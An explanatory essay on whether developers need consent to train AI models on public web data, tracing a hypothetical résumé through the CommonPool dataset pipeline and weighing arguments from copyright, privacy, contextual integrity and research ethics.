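# Consent and the Reuse of Public Data to Train AI Models

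## How public pages, posts and pictures become training data

The companies and laboratories that build large language and image models take much of their training material from the public web. People put it there for other reasons, such as answering a stranger's question about a boiler, reviewing a restaurant or finding a job. Developers usually copy it without asking them. An ethical and legal dispute has grown along with the models over whether developers need permission and what would count as permission.

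Incidental public data is material, such as web pages, posts and pictures, that anyone can reach online and that people made for some purpose other than training AI. Training a model on it is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the one people created or collected the data for. Secondary use is older than AI and often harmless. Historians make secondary use of dead soldiers' letters when they read them, and hospitals do the same when they test stored blood for a disease that was unknown when patients gave the blood.

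Medicine and research ethics have the most developed account of permission, called informed consent. A person gives it freely and for a stated purpose, understands that purpose, and is able to refuse. HPU's *Informed Consent*, a university's guidance for researchers, follows the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, in dividing consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must tell people what they will do, why, and with what risks and benefits, and must let them ask questions and withdraw at any time. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, explains that consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise violate someone's rights, but only if she understands what she is authorizing. Few people who posted a picture in 2014 had any idea that a machine might learn from it, so it is hard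 to treat their posts as consent to that use.

### One résumé and the people behind it

Suppose a graphic designer is looking for work in 2016. She saves her résumé as a picture and posts it on a portfolio site with her name in the caption. The résumé includes her phone number, a portrait that a photographer friend took, and the name and number of a former manager as a reference. A stranger likes the layout and copies the picture to an image-sharing site. The designer finds a job and takes her own page down. Years later, a company she has never heard of trains a model on the stranger's copy.

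Several people have a stake in that picture. The designer is its author. The uploaders, who put the copies online, are the designer for the first and the stranger for the second. The designer and the manager are both data subjects, people the data is about, though the manager neither wrote nor uploaded anything. The rights holders, who own the copyright, are probably the designer for the text and layout and the friend for the portrait. Each website also has a site host, which runs it and sets the terms on which others may copy its pages.

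*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) draws most of these distinctions and points out that a data subject may never have known about the upload, let alone agreed to it. One party's consent therefore does little to establish anyone else's. The image-sharing site can allow a crawler to copy its pages, but it can't consent for the manager whose phone number appears on them.

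### CommonPool, step by step

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, for a contest in which everyone trains the same model with the same code and competes only on the choice of training data. The model is a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with words. It turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts it until the lists for a true pair are closer together than those for mismatched pairs. Many companies do not disclose what they train on, but CommonPool's curators documented nearly every step, so we can follow the designer's résumé through the process and check at each stage whether anyone might have asked her permission.

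The material starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web, following links from page to page and storing what it finds. Gadre and colleagues used all its snapshots from 2014 to November 2022. Common Crawl was the first party in the chain that could have asked for permission, but it only checked each site's robots.txt, a file in which a host lists the parts of the site that crawlers should leave alone. In effect, it treated a host's silence as permission, and it did not ask authors, uploaders or data subjects.

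The curators extracted from the snapshots the address of every image that came with alt-text, the short description that web authors attach for people who cannot see the picture. Using these descriptions as captions is therefore itself a secondary use. After removing duplicate pairs of address and text, the curators had about 88 billion pairs. They compared only addresses and wording at this stage, not the pictures themselves, so an image posted at two addresses stayed in twice. They did not ask uploaders for consent at this point, even where a page gave a way to reach them, and it is hard to see how they could have done so for 88 billion pairs.

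Between December 2022 and March 2023 they tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. If the designer's own page had been gone by then, her original would have dropped out, while the stranger's copy would still have been downloaded. Downloading meant contacting each host's server again, which gave them a second chance to check the host's wishes. When Hong and colleagues examined the download tool in 2025, it skipped images that carried their own no-crawling tag but did not check the site's robots.txt.

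The curators then used a toxicity-scoring program to remove pairs whose captions scored above a low threshold for obscenity, threats and similar content, and an image classifier to remove pairs with explicit pictures. These two filters removed about 19 percent of the pool and left 13.6 billion pairs. Another program marked the positions of the faces it detected so that the download script could blur them. No filter checked whether the people in the pictures had given consent, and it is not obvious how one could, because an image file does not show whether they did. According to Hong and colleagues, the curators also did not run a tool to remove plain identifiers such as e-mail addresses and social security numbers.

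The curators also removed about 3 percent of the downloads because they were near-copies of the images used to grade contestants' models, and a model trained on them would score too high. That left 13.1 billion pairs, from which the curators drew 12.8 billion at random.

CommonPool's curators then released a table of image addresses, captions and measurements, not the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that fetches each one from its address. The table's licence allows commercial use but does not cover the images, and the curators describe CommonPool as a research artifact and advise against building products on it. Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and its subsets. Each user who ran the script made new copies of the pictures and could have asked permission first, but the script has no step for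 doing so.

With the dataset, Gadre and colleagues published a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about where data comes from. In it they acknowledged that they had notified nobody and had held no formal ethics review. On whether individuals had consented, they pointed to robots.txt and added that some images might have gone online without the consent of the people in them. They directed removal requests to a page run by LAION, a German nonprofit that builds similar datasets. This opt-out arrangement keeps data in use unless someone objects, which is of little help to people who do not know they are in the dataset. An opt-in arrangement would have required permission before any data was used.

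### What an audit found in the pool

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion pictures, too many to look through, so Hong and colleagues took a sample. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, 12.8 million entries that the curators had chosen at random. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The team used software to read text inside the images, searched for keywords, and ran a Microsoft tool that flags names and identity numbers. They then checked the flagged items by eye, because the tool often mistook random digits for account numbers.

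To count résumés, for example, the team searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake. The team then looked for each person online and kept the 168 documents that matched a public profile or news item on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year. Multiplying by a thousand to cover the whole pool, and allowing for sampling error, gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of real people. The true figure is probably higher, because the count left out people without a public profile and the search was mostly in English.

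Many of the 168 gave home or work addresses, birth dates, marital status or religion, and a few gave a driver's licence or passport number. Some named the applicant's children or referees. Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare hosted 134 of the 168, which suggests that the copy in the dataset is often somebody else's upload, as in the designer's case.

The 136,000 images are a tiny share of the pool, roughly one in 94,000, but that is still a large number of people, and many of them had written down nearly everything an identity thief would want. A résumé is arguably among the most deliberately public things a person writes, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some professions expect a public record of one's career. Neither point applies to the credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates they also found.

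The team also ran a second, commercial face detector over 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none, and a check by eye confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. This suggests that 100 to 119 million images in the whole pool have faces that the download script leaves unblurred. Most of these faces are small, under 400 square pixels, and hard to recognize on their own. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a young child.

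The misses were to be expected, since Gadre and colleagues' own test had shown that their detector failed on about one in ten images with visible faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the table of face positions, which is meant to protect people, then works as an index to their faces.

### A medical photograph in LAION-5B

A year before CommonPool, LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about five billion image addresses also drawn from Common Crawl. In September 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine searched it with a recent picture of herself and found two before-and-after photographs of her face. Her surgeon had taken them in 2013 while treating the effects of a rare genetic condition. PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022) describes the authorization form, on which she had marked that the photographs were for her file only. The surgeon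 died in 2018, and nobody knows how the pictures reached the web.

Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed from the artist's records that her medical photos were in the dataset. The reporter also found thousands of similar patient photos there. Their status was unclear, and some of the patients may well have agreed to publication.

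A friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to get the pictures removed. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, answered that the best way was to ask the hosting website to take them down. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote. Beaumont later helped collect the data for CommonPool.

His answer was true, and removing a picture at its source stops later users of the list from fetching it. But it doesn't affect copies developers had already downloaded or models they had already trained, and LAION could have deleted the entry from its own list. LAION did have a form for European citizens, but it covered a photograph only if the image's metadata gave the person's name. Lapine was a Californian whose name was not attached to the pictures and who wanted to keep it that way. Rich Skrenta, executive director of Common Crawl, from which LAION drew its links, told the Associated Press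 that filtering was LAION's job, as Fortune (2024) reported in a story about photographs of Brazilian children in the same dataset.

Lapine had refused consent in writing nine years earlier, whereas in most disputes over training data nobody can say whether the person would have agreed. But her refusal was in a doctor's file, where the process that collected the picture could not have found it.

### Text, votes and edits

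A training signal is whatever in the data changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pictures with captions are one kind, but for language models the main signal is text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a document, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next fragment more likely.

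*Olmo 3* (2025) documents one such collection. Most of its text comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from mid-2013 to late 2024, which its developers cut down with automatic rules and a filter for English. Other developers also remove some personal information, which *K2-V2* (2025) lists among the cleaning steps for its 99 snapshots. As with the pictures in CommonPool, nobody asked the people who wrote the forum replies in these collections for permission.

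A less visible signal comes from people who wrote nothing. After pretraining, developers teach a model which of two possible answers people prefer, and paying people to compare answers is expensive. Web forums are full of such comparisons already. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes three datasets that its researchers built from them:

- From Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, they took 5.8 million pairs of answers. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded, plus one if the person who asked had accepted it. So an accepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 4, the same as an answer with 15 upvotes that nobody had accepted, and the two could not form a pair. Where scores differed, the higher one counted as better.
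- From Reddit they took 1.1 million pairs of comments, with the more upvoted one as the better. The boards they chose included one for relationship advice.
- From Wikipedia they took 1.4 million edits in which a volunteer had undone suspected vandalism, and labelled the restored text as better than the vandalized version.

The practice has grown. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, made about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange votes. Their model gives the two answers in a pair scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and puts the probability that people prefer the first at $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. Training raises that probability when voters preferred the first answer. A language model can then learn to write answers that score well. When the team added this step to Alibaba's own training process, results on its internal tests rose by 4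 to 8 percent. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) still uses votes on jokes, stories and mathematics answers as preference data.

Voters don't fit well into the list of parties above. They are hardly authors, a click is not a work that anyone could own, and the vote total next to an answer doesn't identify them. Someone who upvotes an answer on Stack Exchange means to tell other readers that it helped, but her vote, pooled with millions of others, also helps determine how a commercial assistant answers.

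### Four positions

The designer posted her résumé so that employers would read it. People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether posting it gave permission to train a model on it. Some hold that publishing something lets others read it and learn from it, and that training is a way of learning. Others hold that a new use needs new permission, because the designer agreed only to be considered for a job. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the test is whether information keeps moving by the norms of the setting it came from, so the answer depends on what people involved in hiring may ordinarily do with a résumé. A further position is modeled on medical research, where an independent committee can sometimes approve a study of old records without contacting every patient for permission.

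Part of this dispute is about principle, which evidence can't settle, but much of it depends on facts that people can find out. These include what people expected when they posted and what they would accept if asked. Another is whether a trained model keeps the résumé in a form that someone could extract, or only general patterns about what résumés look like. Copyright and privacy law may already require permission, though not in the same cases. The designer may have no way to refuse that a developer would notice and obey. The case for using her résumé without asking would be much weaker if developers could build models about as good without it, or remove it after training.

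## The view that publishing something permits others to learn from it

On this view, the designer gave all the permission anyone needed to learn from her résumé when she posted it on the open web instead of mailing it to chosen employers. Once it was there, she could not choose who read it or control what they took from it. A rival could study her layout, or a sociologist could count how many applicants mention their marital status, without asking her. By the same reasoning, a company can train a model on it without asking her, even though she did not foresee that use.

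Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, states the view bluntly. In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, Reisner (2025) quotes him as saying "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there. He also said that "the robots are people too," according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The argument can work even if robots aren't people, provided that developers take from a page what any reader could have taken for free.

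### Reading, copying and learning

*Fair Learning* (Lemley and Casey, 2021) developed this argument about copyright in a law review before chatbots were common. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the facts and ideas to everyone. It restricts copying and public performance, but nobody needs a licence to read. Lemley and Casey argue that most developers want the unprotected part. The makers of a self-driving car collect street photographs because some of them contain stop signs, and they don't need the photographer's choice of light and angle. Someone who builds language software copies a forum reply to see how people put words together.

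Lemley and Casey concede an obvious gap in the analogy with a human reader. A person can read a work without copying it, but training requires a stored copy of the whole work. They treat that copy as a step toward obtaining something anyone may have, and they note that people who read on a screen now make copies too. They conclude that humans and machines should each be "entitled to learn from a copyrighted work in the way they naturally learn."

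Some critics of the big technology companies agree. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) that search engines, digital library indexes and the automated analysis of scientific papers all depend on the same freedom to copy works in bulk without asking their owners. Owners who could veto machine analysis could veto these as well. Common Crawl's history supports the point. It dates from 2007, and for most of the time since then its users were mainly researchers in various fields, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

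Asking permission would also be difficult, since CommonPool's curators would have had to do it billions of times. Lemley and Casey point out that most photographs carry no record of who owns them. They conclude that a rule requiring permission would stop the use, or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that had already gathered data for other purposes, rather than get the owners paid. EFF similarly worries that only the largest firms can afford to negotiate millions of licences.

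Gaps in the data also make models worse. Face recognition software makes more mistakes on members of small racial groups because developers have fewer pictures of them. In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, predicts that a model trained only on licensed news and journals would handle dialect, slang and obscure technical subjects poorly. It adds that countries with strict data rules will fall behind, and cites a count of 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from the European Union. This count is weak evidence about data rules because the three also differ in money, chips and much else, and ITIF says only that access to data may be one reason for the gap.

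Difficulty in asking does not by itself create permission. If you can't find a bicycle's owner, you still may not ride it away. Holders of the view can answer that taking a bicycle deprives its owner of it and learning from a page does not. But then their argument depends on that claim about learning, and the difficulty of asking only makes the claim more burdensome to reject. Asking may also become easier. ASCAP and BMI, two American organizations, already license music on behalf of its many owners, and Lemley and Casey thought similar bodies might one day do this for training data, though not soon.

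### Data and the information people extract from it

Samaritans, a British charity that helps people in distress, released a Twitter plug-in called Samaritans Radar that alerted users when an account they chose to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. Although the tweets were public, the plug-in drew widespread criticism and the charity withdrew it within days. A similar service in New Zealand was reportedly widely accepted. Elisa Orrù uses such cases in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* to argue that whether a reuse is acceptable must depend on something besides public availability.

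Her candidate comes partly from the German legal scholar Marion Albers. For Albers, data are signs recorded on some carrier, and information is the meaning somebody draws from them in a particular setting. When a woman posts a photograph of herself at a party, the data are the pixels. The information she means to convey is that she was there, or that she has an interesting life. The same pixels also allow a company to measure her face and find her in other pictures, as Clearview AI and PimEyes do for their customers. Orrù discusses an argument by Stephan Schindler and Gerrit Hornung that posting a portrait does not in itself publish those measurements. Getting them takes a special technical process, which in many cases did not exist when the picture went online. The same gap exists for other kinds of data, since someone can infer ethnicity from a postcode.

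Orrù's distinction explains a complaint that Lemley and Casey found perverse. Partly to make face recognition less biased, IBM had collected millions of photographs that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The press attacked the company anyway. On Orrù's distinction, a licence to reuse a picture does not settle whether a company may also measure the face in it.

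Defenders of the publication view can reply that readers have always inferred more than writers intended. A friend may notice that someone's cheerful posts sound depressed, and no one thinks he needed her consent to notice. They can also say that most training extracts nothing about anyone in particular. A model that learns from a million résumés that people list their latest job first has learned nothing about the designer. This second point is good if the model keeps only patterns, which is a question of fact. The comparison with a friend is weaker, because no friend could match faces across more than three billion pictures, as Clearview did. Lemley and Casey share the worry about such uses but think copyright is the wrong tool for preventing them.

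Orrù does not think the distinction is enough on its own either. It leaves open whether people need protection only for sensitive information, such as health or religion, or for anything they did not mean to share. If the test is whether someone used a special technical process, it is unclear whether ordinary statistics count or only machine learning. Because information becomes sensitive through its use, regulators would have to judge each case afterwards or keep a list of forbidden purposes, which would miss any that nobody had thought of yet.

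She therefore proposes a mixed approach. Moving data out of the setting where people shared it is a warning sign, and whoever wants to reuse the data must then show convincingly that the new use fits the norms of that setting. The distinction between data and information helps to decide whether it does. Legislators can change those norms where they protect people poorly. This approach puts the burden on the company rather than the designer, who cannot track where her résumé goes. The drawback is that a developer using a Common Crawl archive would have to justify its use for an enormous range of settings. It could perhaps do so by type of site, with one justification for encyclopedias and another for support groups, but defenders of open data would see this as effectively a demand for permission.

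### Pages that the people in them did not publish

The argument from publication applies only to people who published something. The designer's former manager posted nothing, and Lapine, whose medical photographs turned up in LAION-5B, had refused in writing to let them be published. Schindler and Hornung apply their argument only to portraits that people posted of themselves, because they see no lawful basis in European data protection law for processing other portraits.

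Newspapers raise a related difficulty because they publish on conditions. Some paywalls rely on code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler does not run that code and so captures the whole article, according to Reisner's reporting, which PPC Land summarizes. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, denied that Common Crawl goes behind paywalls and wrote that it collects only publicly accessible pages. Both accounts could be accurate. A server that sends the full text to everyone who requests it has made the text technically accessible, though hardly any subscriber would conclude that the newspaper was giving it away. The argument from publication depends on what the publisher accepted, so technical accessibility is not enough to support it.

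A developer could reply that a crawler cannot distinguish a leaked page from any other, and that whoever leaked it is to blame. ITIF also recommends that developers run software to find and remove sensitive details before training, such as Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that detects things like phone numbers and credit card details. That would probably catch the manager's number, but it would not have helped Lapine, since a before-and-after photograph looks the same whether or not the patient agreed to its release. Ignorance excuses a developer who could not have known about a leak, but only until someone writes in about it, as Lapine's friend did to LAION.

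### Whether people keep publishing

The argument also assumes that people will keep publishing pages openly. People write for readers, customers or the company of others, and human readers sometimes give something back. In *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), Christophe Henner, a former chair of the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, describes how a reader who notices a mistake in an article clicks "edit" and becomes a contributor. Crawlers that gather training data do not contribute in this way.

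In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) collected figures on how many pages companies fetch for each visitor they send back. Conventional search engines fetch about five. In mid-2026 OpenAI's figure was in the high hundreds, and Anthropic's had fallen below 2,000 from tens of thousands a year earlier. These numbers probably overstate the imbalance, because visits from apps often carry no record of where they came from. Cloudflare, which publishes the figures, also sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers.

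The most direct evidence on willingness to publish comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free. In the summer of 2020 it released 25,000 of them as a dataset for AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared photographers whose work was in the release with others on the site. Those in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual and added new pictures much more slowly. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly. Photographers in the dataset may have posted some of their pictures on other sites instead. The study covers one event on one site, before image generators were widely used, and the photographers could find out that their work was included. Most people whose pages are in Common Crawl don't know it, so they can't respond in this way.

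For Wikipedia the best evidence concerns visits. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results to everyone in the United States, but not yet in Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. Search visits to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 a month, or 15.7 percent. Visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8 percent, for reasons that had nothing to do with the American launch. Dividing what remained in English by what remained in German gives

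$$\frac{1-0.157}{1-0.108} \approx 0.945,$$

so English articles lost about 5.5 percent relative to the German trend. The same comparison with French gives 4.8 percent. The loss among Americans was probably larger, since they make up only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's readers.

This doesn't show that training drove readers away. The summaries replace visits by answering questions on Google's own page, and would do so even if every source had agreed to training. Fewer visits also don't necessarily mean fewer edits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier work that found falling readership of Wikipedia articles similar to ChatGPT's output, but only weak evidence of reduced editing. They also cite studies in which people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a programming site, after ChatGPT's launch, and one in which Reddit threads gained comments after Google introduced its summaries.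 New registrations on Wikipedia fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2025, but the decline began years before chatbots, and Henner argues that AI sped it up rather than caused it.

Defenders of open reuse have a theoretical answer too. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, models people who contribute to a shared resource because they want it to be good. In the model, when AI trained on their work can supply similar contributions, people have more reason to make the ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. This may fit a volunteer who cares about an encyclopedia, but it fits a photographer looking for clients less well. EFF adds that copyright owners made the same predictions of ruin about search engines, the photocopier and the VCR. Search engines, however, sent readers back to the pages they copied.

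### Regulating outputs instead of inputs

ITIF generally proposes leaving data collection largely alone and regulating what the finished systems do. Governments would prohibit systems from disclosing non-public personal information and would treat a leak through a model like any other unauthorized disclosure. For copyright, Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* similarly distinguishes training on a work from using the model to produce something substantially similar.

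ITIF gives two reasons for this. It argues that models do not store documents in a retrievable form and that removing one person's influence after training is extremely hard. The first claim is too simple, since models can reproduce some of their training material. The second counts against ITIF's position, because a developer has more reason to be careful before training if it can't undo a mistake afterward.

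In practice ITIF does ask for care before training. It proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who obey machine-readable opt-outs, filter out sensitive personal information and describe their data in general terms. The first two conditions are rules about inputs. However, the opt-outs would come from website operators, so the designer's objection would count only if the image-sharing site also objected.

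Lemley and Casey also thought free learning was harder to defend when a system learns to produce work that competes with its sources, such as a new pop song in a particular singer's style. In 2021 they could treat such systems as exceptions, but software that writes and draws is now the most familiar kind of AI. EFF, which also defends the view, does not accept competition of this general sort as a reason to restrict training.

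The defensible version of this view is narrower than Skrenta's remark. People who deliberately publish something accept that strangers will learn general things from it, and developers may also learn from it without asking each person, unless that person objects. A model may therefore learn from the designer's résumé how designers describe their work, but it may not give out her phone number or her manager's. A company that wanted to measure the face in her portrait would need a justification other than her having posted it.

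## The view that a new use needs new permission

When the graphic designer posted her résumé in 2016, she let employers read it. People who hold that a new use needs new permission think she agreed to little more than that. A surgeon with permission to remove a patient's kidney stone has to ask again before removing the kidney. On this view, a company also has to ask her before training a model on the résumé, even if the page was easy to find.

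### Why control over information matters

Defenders usually appeal to autonomy. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, a philosophical article, takes autonomy to mean control over important aspects of one's own life, so people have less of it when they cannot control who gets their information. Control also helps them choose how they appear to others and what relationships they form. The designer probably tells her sister things she keeps from clients, and she would struggle to keep the two relationships apart if clients knew everything her sister knows. On this account, a company can wrong her by using her information without asking, even if nothing bad happens to her as a result.

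Thomas Ploug, a philosopher at Aalborg University in Denmark, has defended consent for the use of both medical records and public posts. His *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020) answers three ethicists, Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, who wanted to allow low-risk studies of medical records without consent. They reasoned that people have a duty to help others when they can do so easily, much as a passer-by has a duty to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. Ploug replies that research often prevents no harm, and that someone who wants to help strangers can give blood or money instead. So people may have a duty to help others without having a duty to let researchers use their records.

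The state makes people pay for research they did not choose, through taxes. Ploug thinks a medical record is different because it describes an identifiable person and contributes directly to a particular study, while money can go to anything. In his view, someone who hands over her record shares more of the responsibility for what the study leads to than a taxpayer does, and commits herself more strongly to its purpose, so she should choose that purpose.

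How far this reasoning extends to AI depends on the data. A forum reply about a boiler is one of billions of texts, and its writer can't predict what the model will do, so by Ploug's test it resembles tax money more than a medical record. An illustrator is in a very different position if people type her name into an image generator to get pictures in her style. The résumé falls somewhere between, because it is about the designer, but nobody could trace its effect on a model trained on billions of other documents.

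Ploug also answers the complaint that asking permission leaves gaps in the data, which defenders of open reuse make about AI too. He accepts that people who consent may differ from people who don't. But he argues that the difference does not always distort the results, that researchers can partly correct for it, and that someone has to show it causes real harm before it can outweigh the reasons for asking. Face recognition may meet that standard, since the software makes more mistakes on groups with few pictures in the training data. Even there, a company could recruit and pay people from those groups, which would cost more than scraping but would avoid taking anyone's picture without asking.

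### A right not to be profiled

In *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, Ploug (2023) proposes a right not to be profiled by AI from publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Studies suggest that models can predict depression from people's Instagram photographs and tweets. The right would cover all profiling from public data, whether or not it concerned health.

As Orrù explains, this is a negative right, which means that others only have to refrain from doing something. It is also *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts heavily but can give way to other rights, so a legislator could make exceptions. People can waive it by consenting, for example by signing up for an app that looks for early signs of depression in their posts.

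Ploug's reasons are social control and stigma. An insurer or employer who believes that a woman is likely to become depressed can treat her differently without telling her why. If she finds out, she may begin to think of herself as ill, which he calls self-stigmatization. He argues that AI profiling exposes people to these harms more than other data processing does, and that European data protection law guards against it only indirectly.

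Holm's *Should People Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023) raises two objections to this right, which Ploug summarizes and rejects in his reply, *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023). One is that people sometimes have reason to prefer control based on accurate predictions. For example, a driver whose insurer is going to judge her anyway might want it to judge her by how she drives instead of by her age. This objection is weak because people can waive the right, so the driver can agree to the profile.

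The other objection, which seems more serious, is that allowing people to waive the right burdens them unfairly. If applicants can consent to profiling, employers can ask them to, and anyone who declines may look as though she has something to hide. Legislators could forbid employers to ask, but then the rule would no longer leave the matter to individual choice.

One team reached a similar conclusion about its own work after training a classifier on Twitter posts to make autism screening cheaper. The classifier predicted reasonably well. In an *Addendum* to their paper, the researchers acknowledge that they did not obtain explicit consent and report that they deleted all the data and models after the analysis. They warn others against building such models without consent, because insurers, colleges and governments could misuse them. Deleting the model protected the people whose posts trained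 it, but readers of the paper still learn that the method works.

Ploug's right is narrower than a general rule that a new use needs new permission. It would stop a company from inferring the designer's state of mind from her posts, but not from learning how designers lay out a résumé. Orrù objects that nobody can predict what companies will do with public data next, so creating a separate right for each troubling use would leave the law always behind. General-purpose models also make it harder to separate learning from profiling, since a user can paste someone's posts into a chatbot and ask what they reveal about that person.

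### What a click in 2012 agreed to

Suppose a photographer joined a picture-sharing site in 2012. She ticked a box to accept its terms, which allowed the site to share her data with third parties. In 2026 the site sells her pictures to a company that trains image generators. The site can say that she consented, and under the contract it may be right.

Her click was poor informed consent, though. Nobody could have told her about software that produces new pictures on request, because no such product existed. In 2012 she might reasonably have taken "third parties" to mean advertisers. She probably did not read the terms, and if she had, she could only have accepted all of them or gone elsewhere. If she left the site in 2015, she never saw any later version of the terms that mentioned AI.

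The site's one good reply is that people can knowingly agree to uses they cannot foresee. A patient who donates blood for "any future medical research" doesn't know what the studies will be, but she knows she is leaving that open, and she has some idea of what medical research is like. The photographer's click counts in the same way only if she understood that she was letting the site use her photos however it chose. A phrase deep in the terms of service is weak evidence that she did.

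Jennifer Nicholas and colleagues, whom Orrù discusses, propose a stricter practice for mental health research, limiting reuse to social media posts that people have explicitly donated. This would make clear what each person agreed to, but researchers would have to give up nearly everything already online.

### Why asking each person may not work

Critics of individual consent include many people who want more protection for the public. They doubt that asking can provide it.

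Developers cannot describe purposes that nobody has invented yet. This is a decisive objection to permission given in advance, and holders of the view agree, which is why they want companies to come back and ask. But a company that comes back in 2026 still has trouble saying what it is asking for. The purpose of a diabetes study fits in a sentence, but a general-purpose model may translate letters, write advertisements and screen job applicants, and other firms will build products on it that its developer knows nothing about. The most honest request might be "May we use this for almost anything?", which is the kind of permission the view was supposed to rule out. A developer could promise some limits, such as no profiling and no imitation of named people, which would at least tell the person being asked something about the use.

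People also don't read what they are asked to agree to. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on consent banners on European websites. The banners are long and legalistic, many use misleading designs, and people see so many that they stop paying attention. Requests about training data would add to the number people already get. If fifty developers each wrote to the designer twice a year, she would get a hundred requests a year about a single résumé. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of earlier literature, notes that AI and big data can give people too few chances to consent or too many.

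Even a careful reader might not know enough to answer. *Using Open, Public Data for Security Provision*, which concerns European border checks, considers a traveller who agrees to let officials look at public information about her on social media. Some of it may come from other people, and she may have published some by accident because of a site's default settings. She would have to investigate herself first to understand what she was agreeing to. The designer has the same problem, because she doesn't know that a stranger copied her résumé.

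Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that asking for consent often gives people no meaningful control over their data, but that a law that made the choice for them would take away the control they do have. In later work that Orrù quotes, Solove calls rights "at most capable of being a supporting actor" in a larger system of protection.

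To reduce the number of requests, Ploug favours what he calls meta consent, in which people decide in advance how they want to be asked. Someone might give general permission for university research but insist on a separate request for anything commercial. Kyi and colleagues are sceptical of two other methods. A browser setting that answers every site the same way gives a charity the same answer as an advertiser, and software that predicts a person's answers needs a great deal of data about her. None of these methods works for people whom nobody can contact, or for people who appear in someone else's post.

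### What one person's data reveals about others

The objection about other people is more fundamental, because it would remain even if everyone read every notice. Sometimes a person hands over other people's information directly. About 270,000 people downloaded a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife", and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained their data and their friends' data. According to Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), this gave the firm profiles of about 87 million users, more than 300 for each person who downloaded the app. Similarly, anyone who publishes her genome also publishes much of her brother's.

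A company can also learn a pattern from people who volunteer information and apply it to people who don't. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the tyranny of the minority in *Big Data's End Run Around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). If a few people reveal both their shopping habits and their illnesses, a company can work out which habits go with which illness, and then guess from their habits which other customers are ill. Removing names from the data does little to prevent this, because the company can treat a customer as probably ill without knowing who she is.

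Viljoen, an American legal scholar, illustrates the point with two hypothetical men, Adam and Ben. Adam has a tattoo associated with a gang. The FBI photographs it while he is in prison and gives the picture to a company that builds tattoo-recognition software. Police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. In this example, a right to refuse would help both men, because Adam would probably use it and the software would then have no picture to match against Ben's tattoo.

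In the second version, Adam has left the gang and regrets joining it. He posts a picture of his tattoo on a site for enthusiasts and labels it as gang-related, hoping this will help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has agreed to this use and even approves of it, but the police still detain Ben. The story has a factual basis in a 2018 report by privacy activists that the FBI had given 19 companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of tattoos from prisoners and people under arrest.

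The same thing could happen to the designer. Suppose she refuses to let anyone train a model on her résumé, but ten thousand other designers agree. A company can still train a model on their résumés to recognize successful applicants, and an employer can use it to reject her. Her refusal kept her phone number out of the model, which was worth doing, but it could not stop an employer from using the model to judge her.

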